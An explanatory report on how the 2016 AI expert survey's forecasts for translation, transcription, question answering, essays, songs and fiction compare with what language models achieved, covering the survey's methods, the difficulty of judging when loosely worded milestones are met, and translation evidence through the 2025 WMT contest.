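# How the 2016 AI expert survey's forecasts for language and creative work compare with what language models did

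## What did the 2016 survey ask, and what did researchers forecast?

In the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 352 machine learning researchers forecast when artificial intelligence would reach certain abilities. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that people write. Some questions were about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were about 32 much narrower tasks, called milestones, from folding laundry to winning at poker. Respondents said when they expected each milestone to become possible.

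Thirteen of the milestones concern language or creative work. They cover translation, transcription, reading aloud, telephone banking, answering questions, school essays, songs and fiction. In 2016 researchers were building separate systems for translation, speech recognition and question answering. Since then one kind of system, the language model, has taken on most of that work. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can then write, translate and answer questions. The forecasts are specific enough to compare with what language models, and related speech and music systems, have done. By December 2026, nearly ten and a half years after the survey closed, the date by which respondents collectively gave a milestone a 50% chance of being reached had passed for nine of the 13.

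### Who ran the survey and who answered it

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the timing and effects of human-level AI, ran the survey with academic partners Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied.

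A low response rate can skew a survey's results if the people who reply hold unusual views. The organisers tried to limit this bias by keeping the questionnaire to about 12 minutes and leaving its subject out of the invitation. They also compared respondents with a random sample of researchers who had not replied. On average, respondents had fewer citations (2,740 against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1), differences that Grace and colleagues considered small. The comparison rules out a large bias from the traits they measured, but not from other traits.

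AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a web page with fuller results than the paper, reports that each researcher saw only four of the 32 milestones, drawn at random. This further limits the language forecasts, because each milestone received only 24 to 52 responses, and the bestseller received 27. A computer vision specialist could also be asked to forecast AI progress in pop songwriting and telephone banking, and probably few of the machine learning researchers who answered had worked on the task in question.

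### Two ways of asking when

For all respondents, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for the task in under a year if it chose to. A milestone can therefore be feasible even if nobody has built such a system, which makes it harder to judge afterwards.

The organisers put the question in two forms, both of which appear in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). Others estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). The paper gives the middle figure as 25 years, but the questionnaire has 20. In principle, the choice of framing should not matter for anyone with a settled view, because both sets of answers are points on the same curve,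 which shows the probability of feasibility rising over time.

Forecasts differed depending on whether respondents were given fixed probabilities or fixed years. For example, one milestone was for AI to write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. The questionnaire's example was an essay on how whaling affected the industrial revolution. Respondents given fixed probabilities gave median answers of two years for a 10% chance, seven years for a 50% chance and 15 years for a 90% chance. Those given fixed years gave median answers of a 25% chance within ten years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The typical respondent therefore expected even odds around 2023 in the first group and around 2036 in the second. There were 42 answers in all, so each group had about 20 people.

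AI Impacts found that respondents gave later forecasts under fixed years than under fixed probabilities for most of the survey's tasks and occupations, and for the question about machines that outdo people at everything. On that question, the median respondent put a 50% chance 40 years away when asked for a date, but gave only a 30% chance when asked about 40 years. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the same pattern in their 2019 survey, where fixed probabilities produced timelines 57% shorter on a similar question. A review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), lists framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

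The pattern is less consistent among the 13 language and creative milestones. Asking about fixed years gave a later date for even odds on eight of them and an earlier date on two, transcription and a song in a particular artist's style. The two framings agreed on the other three: reading aloud, open-ended questions and translation from a single bilingual document. For the artist's song, the fixed-years group gave a higher probability than the other group within ten years (60% against 50%) but a lower one within 20 years (75% against 90%). With perhaps 20 people in each group, some of this must be noise.

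Nobody has established which framing produces better forecasts. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the research on forecasting, so they averaged over the two framings.

### How three answers became one date

The date that people usually quote for a milestone comes from this average, the aggregate forecast. It takes two steps to compute.

The first step turns each person's three answers into a full curve. Three answers are three points, each pairing a time *t* with a probability *p*. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to them, a standard family of curves that start at zero when *t* is zero and climb towards one. Two numbers fix the curve: a shape *k*, which governs how it bends, and a scale *θ*, which stretches it over a longer or shorter time. The fitting procedure picks the pair that makes the squared misses as small as possible:

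$$\min_{k,\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(p_i-F(t_i;k,\theta)\bigr)^2$$

The second step takes the *N* fitted curves for a milestone and averages their heights at every point in time:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F(t;k_j,\theta_j)$$

The 50% year is the point at which this averaged curve crosses one half.

The essay illustrates the effect of averaging with two hypothetical respondents, one who gave the exact median answers under fixed probabilities and one who gave the exact median answers under fixed years. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 4 years fits the first respondent well, passing through 9%, 52% and 89% at two, seven and 15 years, where the answers were 10%, 50% and 90%. A curve with shape 1.5 and scale 17 years fits the second, passing through 24%, 50% and 88% where the answers were 25%, 50% and 90%. The average of the two curves reaches 50% at about 10.6 years, when the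 first curve is at 74% and the second is at 26%. That is well before 13.5 years, the midpoint between seven and 20. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves of all 42 real respondents and got 9.6 years, or 2026.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined this with data from the 2023 edition of the survey and found that some individual fits were very poor, with the curve barely reflecting one of the three answers. The poorly fitted answer was always the 10% or 90% point, never the 50% point, and using a more flexible family of curves hardly changed the aggregate. Respondents also never saw the curves fitted to their answers. Zhang and colleagues point out another limitation: a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so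 it cannot represent the view of someone who suspects that a task will never be feasible.

The averaging rule matters more. Zhang and colleagues re-analysed the 2016 answers by drawing a single curve from the median of respondents' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters. They preferred this method because it is less sensitive to outlying answers and some evidence suggests that it forecasts better. Their 50% year for the bestseller is 2059, compared with 2049 for Grace and colleagues, probably because of the different rule. For outplaying professional testers on every Atari game, a milestone outside the language group, their year is late 2033, compared with 2025. Adamczewski also found that the choice between mean and median makes a large difference to the aggregate, and was not confident about which is right. The method of combining answers therefore adds an uncertainty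 of some years, occasionally a decade, to an aggregate date.

### The thirteen forecasts

The table lists the 13 milestones in order of their aggregate dates. Grace and colleagues reported the number of answers and the aggregate forecast, which is shown in years from 2016 with the calendar year in brackets. The last two columns show the medians that AI Impacts published separately for the two framings. The fixed-probabilities column gives the number of years to an even chance, and the fixed-years column gives the chance within ten years.

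| Milestone | Wording in brief | Answers | Aggregate 50% date | Median years to 50% | Median chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | Answer easily googled questions with short answers better than an expert who has internet access | 46 | 7.2 (2023) | 5 | 50% |
| Transcription | Transcribe speech in varied accents and a noisy place as well as a typical human | 33 | 7.8 (2024) | 10 | 65% |
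| Translation | Translate most kinds of text, in most popular languages, about as well as a fluent bilingual unskilled at translation | 42 | 8 (2024) | 7 | 50% |
| Telephone banking | Serve a bank's callers as well as human operators, without annoying them more | 31 | 8.2 (2024) | 6 | 40% |
| Reading aloud | Record a written passage so that an expert listener cannot tell it from a voice actor | 43 | 9 (2025) | 10 | 50% |
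| History essay | Write a high-school history essay that would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 42 | 9.6 (2026) | 7 | 25% |
| Open-ended questions | Answer easily googled but open-ended factual questions better than an expert who has internet access | 38 | 9.8 (2026) | 10 | 50% |
| Translation from subtitles | Translate speech in a new language, given only subtitled films in that language | 38 | 10 (2026) | 10 | 30% |
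| Questions without definite answers | Give good answers to factual questions that have no definite correct answer | 47 | 10 (2026) | 10 | 40% |
| Song in an artist's style | Produce a song that experienced listeners cannot tell from a new one by a particular artist | 41 | 10.8 (2027) | 10 | 60% |
| Top-40 song | Compose a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, as a complete audio file | 38 | 11.4 (2027) | 10 | 27.5% |
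| Translation from one bilingual document | Translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, using one document in both languages | 35 | 16.6 (2033) | 20 | 20% |
| Bestseller | Write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 27 | 33 (2049) | 30 | 1% |

Eleven of the 13 aggregate dates fall between 2023 and 2027. The order within that cluster means little, because few people answered each question and the framings and averaging rules can shift a date considerably. For example, the table is not good evidence that researchers thought reading aloud was harder than telephone banking. The medians also look rounded. Under fixed probabilities, the median answer was exactly ten years for seven of the 13 tasks, which seems to mean something like "not soon, but foreseeable".

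The forecasts for two milestones fall well outside the cluster. One is translation from a single bilingual document, as with the Rosetta Stone. The other is writing a bestseller, which the fixed-years group gave a 1% chance of happening within ten years. That group probably had no more than 15 people, but the other group also thought it would take 30 years to reach a 50% chance. Respondents expected a hit song more than 20 years before a bestseller, though both milestones require work good enough for a commercial chart. Perhaps they thought it was much easier to keep three minutes of music coherent than 300 pages of plot, which would have been reasonable in 2016.

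The milestones also describe tasks, not jobs, so the forecast that AI could translate like an untrained bilingual by 2024 is not a forecast about translators' employment. The paper's best-known chart puts translation (2024) and essays (2026) on the same timeline as truck driving (2027) and surgery (2053), but the last two come from a separate block of questions about whole occupations. AI Impacts warns against comparing answers across the blocks. Respondents expected the automation of all occupations far later than machines that could do every task, though the two are nearly the same thing, so asking about jobs evidently drew later answers.

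### What language systems could do in mid-2016

Respondents had quite good systems to look at for some of these tasks and almost nothing for others.

Speech recognition was the most advanced. In April 2016, *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Sercu and colleagues) reported a record word error rate of 6.6%, or about one word in 15, on Switchboard, a standard set of recorded telephone conversations in English. This test did not cover the mixed accents and background noise included in the survey's milestone.

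In early 2016, Google's production translation system was phrase-based, which means it assembled translations from matched fragments of text. In September, three months after the survey closed, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) described a neural network that made roughly 60% fewer errors than the phrase-based system on several popular language pairs. Some respondents may well have known that neural translation was coming.

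Models were much weaker at answering questions about a text. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) released over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, each with its answer somewhere in the accompanying passage. Measured by overlap with the correct answer, their best model scored 51.0% and people scored 86.8%. The model was also given the right passage, whereas the survey's question-answering milestones require a system to find its information on the internet and outperform an expert.

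Language models in 2016 could not follow a story. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) asked models to supply the final word of passages from unpublished novels, each about 75 words long. They kept a passage only if two people in a row had guessed the word after reading all of it and none of ten people could guess it from the last sentence alone. The best models got 0.1% right, while picking a capitalised word from the passage at random would have scored 7.3%.

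That result understates the models' ability, because Paperno and colleagues had first removed every passage that was easy for a set of simple language models. On ordinary passages from the same novels, the best model supplied the right word 21.9% of the time. Still, the weakness was real, and it also appeared in conversation. Paperno and colleagues quote a 2015 chatbot whose replies made sense individually but contradicted each other. It answered "i'm a lawyer" when asked about its job, and "i'm a doctor" when the next question asked what it did.

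In September 2016, a panel of AI researchers convened by Stanford University summarized the field in a text reproduced in AI100's *AI Research Trends (Annotated)* (2021). The panel wrote that language processing was "quickly becoming a commodity" for widely spoken languages with plenty of data, and that research was moving towards systems that could hold a dialogue. The panel did not mention machines writing essays or stories in this summary.

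The forecasts for transcription and the history essay are surprisingly close, given the state of the technology in 2016. Transcription already worked fairly well, and respondents gave it 7.8 years. No system could keep track of a paragraph, let alone sustain an essay's argument, yet respondents gave the history essay 9.6 years, less than two years more. Their answers don't show whether they expected written language to catch up quickly or had no strong view and wrote down something near ten years for both.

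### From the transformer to the models of late 2026

In June 2017, a year after the survey closed, researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that relates every word in a text to the other words directly instead of reading them one at a time. It could train efficiently on far more text than earlier designs, and the main language models since then build on it. Scores on reading questions also rose quickly. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) says the best score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, went from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human level of 91.22 in September 2018.

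In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters that could attempt a new task from a written instruction and a few examples. ChatGPT, which let users chat with a later model in the same line through a simple interface, opened to the public on 30 November 2022. GPT-4 was released on 14 March 2023, six years and nine months after the survey and some months before the earliest of the 13 aggregate dates.

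New generations of models have come out frequently since then. As of December 2026, the leading public models are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

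## When does a loosely worded milestone count as met?

Comparing these models with the 2016 forecasts requires deciding whether and when each milestone was met, which forecasters call resolution. In AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), the organisers described the 32 tasks as "relatively well specified". The tasks are well specified compared with a question about machines that can do everything, but their wording still leaves plenty of room for argument.

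Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, tried in February 2023 to judge whether each of the 32 milestones had been met. He counted ten as met, with a 90% confidence interval from seven to 15, which is wide for a judgement about the past. Within days, readers had changed his mind about two milestones, beating the best StarCraft players and explaining a machine's moves in a game. He added a note about this to the LessWrong copy of his analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*.

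### Feasible but never built

The word "feasible" causes much of the difficulty, because the organisers asked respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to build the system. A working system proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't, because perhaps nobody tried to build it.

The Angry Birds milestone, which is outside the language group, shows how serious this problem can be. In this video game, players catapult birds at towers of blocks to destroy the pigs inside. The milestone was to play new levels better than the best human players. Respondents given fixed probabilities put a 10% chance on this being feasible within two years, 50% within four and 90% within six, or by 2022.

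The survey's organisers took the task from a contest that has run since 2012. *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by the contest's founders, explains that competing programs see only screenshots and have no access to the game's internal physics. Humans were still unbeaten in 2017, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. On the public record, a 90% forecast failed by a wide margin. The blog post *Angry AI Birds* (2022) quotes the contest's organisers as writing that no program based on deep learning had reached their semi-final, and that even the best entrants came nowhere near good human players.

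But respondents had in mind a year's work by one of the richest AI companies, and the entrants were not labs of that kind. The University of Bamberg's *BamBirds are vice champions* reports that the university's team lost the 2021 final to Daniel Lutalo of the Australian National University, who had found a weakness in the team's own open-source program and improved on it. Levermore thought that the milestone remained unmet mostly because no lab had seriously tried.

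Later tests don't settle the matter. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), a review of such tests, reports scores of at most 14 for older contest programs, on a scale where zero is random play and 100 is an average human. In *DeepPHY* (2025), Xu, Bu and colleagues tested 17 general-purpose models that can process images as well as text on 34 levels of the game. The best model solved 41%, a human player solved 65% and random moves solved 18%. Nobody had built or trained any of those models for the game, so the result is weak evidence of what a lab could do if it set out to win.

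A serious attempt can bring fast progress. In October 2026, Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reported that researchers from four American universities had beaten a four-time world champion at that board game by 15 games to one, with four draws. Stratego is an imperfect comparison for Angry Birds, since Google DeepMind had already worked on Stratego in 2022 and a computer can simulate a board game exactly. Nobody knows whether a top lab could have mastered Angry Birds by 2022. In 2023, Levermore was asked about four neglected milestones, including Angry Birds. After less than 15 minutes' thought, he estimated a 40–50% chance that top labs would have achieved two of them if they had started a year earlier.

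### The one-year rule

Levermore needed some way to turn "feasible" into something he could check. He looked for a public system and allowed a year for building it. If a lab shows a working system in February 2023, then in February 2022 it was evidently less than a year or so from having one, so the task was feasible by then. Write *f* for the date when a task became feasible and *d* for the date when somebody first showed a system that does it, both in years:

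$$f \le d-1$$

He was writing about six and a half years after the survey, so he tested the forecasts for five and a half years.

The rule is conservative because it counts only public results. Labs may not attempt a task, or may keep a success private, so the rule can miss milestones that were feasible. For the others it gives only the latest possible date, and the true one may be much earlier. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, just after Levermore's cut-off, and he later accepted that OpenAI must have had the model's abilities by February.

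This bias makes the researchers' forecasts look worse than they deserve if they were too early, and better if they were too late. The effect is probably small for translation, transcription and question answering, which companies sell and have good reason to demonstrate. It could be larger for a song in the style of a living singer, because a lab that could make one has legal reasons not to release it.

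### As good as whom?

Each milestone also needs a comparator, the person or standard the machine must match. The survey's comparators ranged from a typical human for transcription to an expert with internet access for easily googled questions.

Grace and colleagues blurred these differences when they presented the results. In the caption to their milestone chart, they wrote that each milestone was for AI to match or surpass "human expert/professional performance". That is wrong for transcription, and also for translation, which they labeled "vs. amateur human" in their own table of descriptions. In their abstract, they wrote that researchers predict AI will "outperform humans" at translating languages by 2024, but the survey question was about translating roughly as well as an amateur.

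Readers who know the forecast only from the abstract are likely to test it against professional translators and might call it too optimistic, but respondents never saw that standard. A careful reader who commented on Levermore's analysis made a similar mistake. He or she had planned to mark transcription as unmet because software still trailed the best human transcriptionists, until Levermore pointed out that the question specified a typical human.

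The standard of comparison can also change over time. An expert with internet access could use a search engine in 2016 and can also use chatbots in 2026. No chatbot can reliably outdo an expert who can consult the same chatbot, so the comparison only makes sense with the kind of expert respondents would have pictured when they answered.

### Vague amounts and popular success

Other milestones have a clear comparator but an unclear quantity. The translation milestone covers "most types of text" but doesn't specify whether a love poem counts as much as an instruction manual, though people translate far more manuals. Its "most popular languages" could mean the majority of popular languages or the handful with the most speakers. In early 2023 Levermore marked translation as not met, partly because three bilingual friends believed they could still translate web pages better than AI. A reader marked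 it as met after running a few quick tests on ChatGPT, and the wording is loose enough that both judgments were defensible.

"High grades" has the same problem. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* had ChatGPT write the whaling essay and sent it to a history teacher, who gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass for British pupils aged 14 to 16. The commenter thought this was not quite a high mark. A different school or a more generous teacher could have judged the same essay differently.

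Two of the creative milestones, the Top 40 song and the bestseller, rely on commercial success, which depends partly on famous names, marketing budgets and luck. A machine's song might be as good as the hits but fail to chart because nobody promotes it. Another might chart because listeners are curious about a song by a machine, or because a star put their name to it.

Both milestones require work "good enough" for the list, which suggests that the organisers meant the lists as a gauge of quality and that the work need not actually appear on them. They worded the poker milestone the same way, as playing "well enough to win the World Series of Poker", and Levermore counted it as met although the tournament is for human players. Poker is easier to judge, because researchers can test a program against professionals outside the tournament. Novels have no equivalent test, and a blind test of readers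 would measure something slightly different from what sells.

### What may a system have seen beforehand?

The most instructive dispute over Levermore's verdicts concerned a milestone that required a system to write concise, efficient and readable Python code for simple procedures such as quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. The organisers added the condition that the system is "given only" a specification of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work.

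By 2023, language models such as OpenAI's Codex could write quicksort on request, but they had been trained on enormous amounts of public code that included many copies of it. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought this training disqualified them, because the milestone allowed only a specification and some examples.

Levermore disagreed. He took "given" to describe what the user supplies when setting the task, after training is over, and argued that the organisers would have written "trained only on" if they had meant to restrict training. He pointed to the StarCraft milestone, in which a system must beat the best players "given a video of the screen". He argued that such a system could surely train on more than that video, as long as it used nothing else while playing.

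The rest of the questionnaire offers some support to each side. In Levermore's favour, the organisers evidently knew how to write an explicit limit on training when they wanted one, because the milestone for the board game Go requires the system to win after "training only on as many games" as the best human players have played.

Stein-Perlman has the stronger case, though. The milestone for translating from subtitles describes a system "given only unlimited films with subtitles in the new language", and the organisers added that it may also have training data for other languages. They would not have needed to add this if "given only" had nothing to do with training. In a neighbouring milestone, a system must learn to sort long lists without "being given the form of the solution". The organisers contrasted this with an earlier program that had trained on step-by-step records of the solution,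 so there too, what a system is given includes its training data.

Whether the milestone has been met depends on the reading. On Levermore's reading, language models had met it by February 2023, about a year and a half before the aggregate forecast's 50% date. On Stein-Perlman's, a model trained on public code can never meet it, however well it programs. We also can't know which reading respondents had in mind in 2016. They were answering a 12-minute questionnaire, and some may have read the condition differently from others, in which case the aggregate forecast averages answers to two different questions. The same doubt applies to the two language milestones that limit a system's material: translation from subtitles and translation from a single bilingual document.

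### Clearer questions and what they cost

Decision analysts have a standard test for whether an event is clearly defined. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of their field, proposed imagining a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and measuring instrument but exercises no judgement. The event passes if the clairvoyant could say whether it happened without asking for clarification.

Few of the 2016 milestones would pass the clairvoyant test, under which a question is well defined only if someone who could see the future could answer it. A clairvoyant could list every song in every future Top 40 but could not say whether some other song was good enough to be there. "Feasible" is even harder to judge, because a clairvoyant sees everything that happens but not what a lab would have managed in a year it spent on something else.

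Question writers can pass the test by replacing judgement with measurement, but they may end up asking about something else. The forecasting site Metaculus' question *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score" comparable to that of professional translators?* relies on BLEU, an automatic score that IBM researchers introduced in 2002. BLEU rises as a machine's output gets closer to a human translation of the same text. Anyone can compute it, but a good translation that uses different words will score badly. Someone could forecast BLEU scores very well and still have little idea when machines would translate like a bilingual amateur.

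Precise questions also depend on someone maintaining the benchmark they use. Metaculus once asked for the best score in the 2019/2020 edition of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of whether machines can work out what a pronoun refers to. Although the question was plain, its official result was "Ambiguous". The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, had a milder version of this problem with LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test whose problems change over time. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. Later sets may produce lower scores, so the institute decided that the question would resolve at 33% or higher regardless of later results.

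The other remedy is to keep the broad question and appoint judges. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the same institute's monthly survey of more than 300 experts. One question presents three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The rapid one includes AI that writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, which no benchmark measures. The panel's members will settle the question in December 2030 by voting on which scenario best matches the world. Until then, they forecast how the votes will divide. On average they expected 23% to go to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one.

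A panel can weigh things that no instrument can, but its members are forecasting one another's opinions. A respondent who is certain that rapid progress is coming, but expects 40% of colleagues to deny it, should answer 60%. So should a respondent who is quite unsure what will happen but whose best guess for the vote is 60%. The expected share of votes is therefore not the probability of the scenario. The institute first reported the 23% as a probability, then corrected the report after outside critics objected. Members may also judge the outcome in a way that suits their own earlier forecasts. Somebody also has to keep the panel together for years, and nobody arranged that in 2016.

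### Two verdicts for each milestone

Without a panel or a precise measure, the fairest approach is to show the disagreement. This report therefore gives each of the 13 language and creative milestones two verdicts, one for the strict reading (the most demanding interpretation that the wording reasonably allows) and one for the loose reading (the least demanding). For the Python milestone, Stein-Perlman's interpretation would be the strict reading and Levermore's the loose one.

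Each verdict of "met" includes the first public system that met the milestone on that reading, and the gap between the system's appearance and the 50% date of the aggregate forecast. For example, the 50% date for the history essay is 9.6 years after the survey, or early 2026. A system that appeared in early 2024 would be two years ahead of the forecast. One that appeared in early 2027 would be one year behind it but would still count as on time, because under the one-year rule it shows that the task was feasible in early 2026.

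Both readings must use the comparator from the questionnaire, not from the paper's abstract or chart, and keep it as it was in 2016. A verdict of "not met" means that nobody has publicly shown a system that does the task. For a neglected task, that is weak evidence that nobody could build one.

This procedure still requires judgement about which interpretations are reasonable, so another judge could draw the limits elsewhere. Where the two verdicts differ, the forecast's gap is a range from one reading to the other rather than a single figure.

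## Can machines translate as well as an untrained bilingual person?

Three of the survey's milestones concern translation. The main one required a machine to translate about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating. As Grace and colleagues published it, the milestone covered most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones "like Czech, Chinese and Arabic". Respondents gave it an even chance of being feasible by mid-2024. The other two milestones are much harder and involve languages that are new to the machine.

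Researchers usually test machine translation against professional translators rather than untrained bilinguals, so most of the evidence is indirect. A machine that matches professionals is presumably better than an untrained bilingual, and even one that does worse than professionals may still be better.

### How to grade a translation

The cheapest method is an automatic score such as BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a machine's translation shares with a human one, called the reference. A related score, chrF, counts shared strings of up to six characters, which is fairer to languages like Czech, where words change their endings. If *P* is the share of the machine's strings that also occur in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's strings that the machine produced, then

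$$\text{chrF}=100\times\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

Researchers usually set chrF's *β* to 2, so that omissions lower the score more than additions do. An exact copy of the reference scores 100. A good translator's version would score well below 100 when compared with another good translator's, so no particular chrF score shows that a translation is as good as an amateur's.

Newer automatic measures score translations with a neural network trained on people's ratings, or by prompting a language model to grade them. Developers can train their systems to score well on these measures. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from WMT, the field's annual translation contest. The developers of one entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had trained it on feedback from measures closely related to the contest's own automatic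 ones. It came first on the contest's automatic measures in every language pair that people also graded, except English to Bhojpuri. Human annotators mostly ranked it lower, and in Egyptian Arabic they gave it 3.2 points out of 100.

People grade translations in two main ways. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and label its type and severity (minor or major). A formula then converts the errors into penalty points, most commonly one for a minor error and five for a major one. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT now uses for most languages, annotators also mark minor and major errors but then score the passage from 0 to 100 themselves.

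Human graders disagree a good deal. In the 2025 contest, 39 people graded a common set of English-to-Chinese translations, and the average correlation between any two was only 0.23, where 1 means perfect agreement. A researcher who regraded 40 documents translated into Serbian found that the official annotators had failed to flag words that don't exist and marked correct passages as wrong. Much of this noise averages out over hundreds of passages, but a gap of a point or two between a machine's score and a person's means little.

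To compare machines with people, organisers add a professional translation to the set and have annotators grade it the same way. The result depends on the translator as well as the machine. Kocmi and colleagues point out that WMT's professional translations may contain errors and don't necessarily get the careful editing that a published book or a sworn legal translation would. In a podcast from the language-industry publication Slator, Tom Kocmi added that the translators deal with fatigue and time pressure, and may not use machine output as a starting point. He considers claims of human parity unreliable.

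### Microsoft's claim of parity in 2018

In March 2018, less than two years after the survey, Microsoft made the best-known claim that a machine had matched human translators. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue, Chen and colleagues (2018) had bilingual crowd workers score translations of news sentences by Microsoft's system and by professionals. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores, and they found no such difference.

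Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that grading one sentence at a time had hidden some of the machine's errors. A sentence can read well alone and still be wrong in its article, for instance because it uses a different name for something mentioned two lines earlier. They asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with the human translations and choose which conveyed the meaning better. The translators had no significant preference when they judged isolated sentences, but when they judged whole articles, they preferred the human version 52% of the time and the machine's 37% of the time.

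*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way, 2018) identified another problem. Half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English news, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier to turn back into English. On sentences originally written in Chinese, human translations were rated higher than machine translations. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the two than non-experts did.

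Freitag, Foster, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professionals mark errors in the 2020 contest's English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. The professionals again clearly preferred the human translations, although crowd workers had ranked some machine translations above them.

These studies refuted the claim that machines had caught up with professionals, but the 2016 question only required them to match an untrained bilingual person. Such a person might well have translated Chinese news worse than Microsoft's system did in 2018. The evidence for Czech is stronger. *Transforming Machine Translation* (Popel, Tomkova, Tomek and colleagues, 2020) tested an English-to-Czech system on news, with graders who could see the surrounding text. They found that the system preserved meaning better than a professional agency's translations, but they rated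 the human versions as more fluent. So by 2020, machines translated news at or near a professional level in some respects, in two of the three languages named in the survey. However, news is only one type of text, and each of these systems was built for particular languages.

### The dispute of 2023

By early 2023, a single language model could translate many kinds of text between many languages. Levermore still marked the milestone as unmet, but the blogger Scott Alexander disagreed with him after quick tests of ChatGPT.

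Levermore had other reasons besides his three bilingual friends. The English edition of the French newspaper *Le Monde* used an AI tool, but it also employed translation agencies and had native English-speaking journalists edit the results. He also knew of an organisation that paid untrained bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese. Its chief executive used AI to help the students but not to replace them. The second example is more relevant because the students are almost exactly the kind of translator the survey compared AI with. But Levermore acknowledged that the organisation might have been slow to adopt better technology.

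None of this is strong evidence. People who judge their own translations against a machine's have an obvious bias, and Alexander's tests included no human translation for comparison. Another reader reported that software usually translated between English and Italian better than they did, but struggled with idioms. Alexander eventually accepted Levermore's verdicts, though he remained less sure about translation than about any other milestone.

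Yan, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2024) later gathered better evidence in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, which graded translations by GPT-4 and by junior, mid-level and senior professionals across several language pairs and subjects. GPT-4 made about as many errors as the junior translators and more than the experienced ones. It tended to translate too literally, while the human translators sometimes read too much into the background of a text.

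Of these studies, this one matches the survey's question most closely. Junior translators have little experience, but they translate for a living, and a bilingual person with no skill at translating would probably make more errors. GPT-4 therefore seems to have passed the amateur standard in the languages tested, which did not include Arabic or Czech.

### The 2025 contest

WMT's 2025 translation contest covered all three languages named in the survey. Kocmi and colleagues compared 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of them, and the organisers collected the other 24, which were mostly general-purpose language models. People graded the translations in 16 language pairs, 15 of which included a professional human translation.

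The organisers chose hard texts because earlier tests had become too easy to separate the best systems. For news, social media and speech, they used a neural network to predict from the source text alone how badly machines would translate each document, then kept the ones predicted to be hardest. The English news texts were opinion pieces, which are more literary than ordinary reporting. Social media posts came from Mastodon, and the speech came from YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds. Systems received the video and a machine-made transcript that contained errors. People then graded the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most.

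Even so, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the professional translation in ten of the 15 language pairs. The human translation finished in the top group in only six. The table gives average ESA scores for the human translation and two general-purpose language models in 12 of the pairs.

| Language pair | Professional human | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 80.8 | 88.7 |
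| Czech to German | 82.8 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.1 | 92.9 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 84.0 | 83.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 60.6 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 83.7 | 85.8 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 76.2 | 83.4 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 87.9 | 90.3 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 92.5 | 94.2 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 82.8 | 94.9 |
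| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 72.2 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 68.0 | 77.6 |

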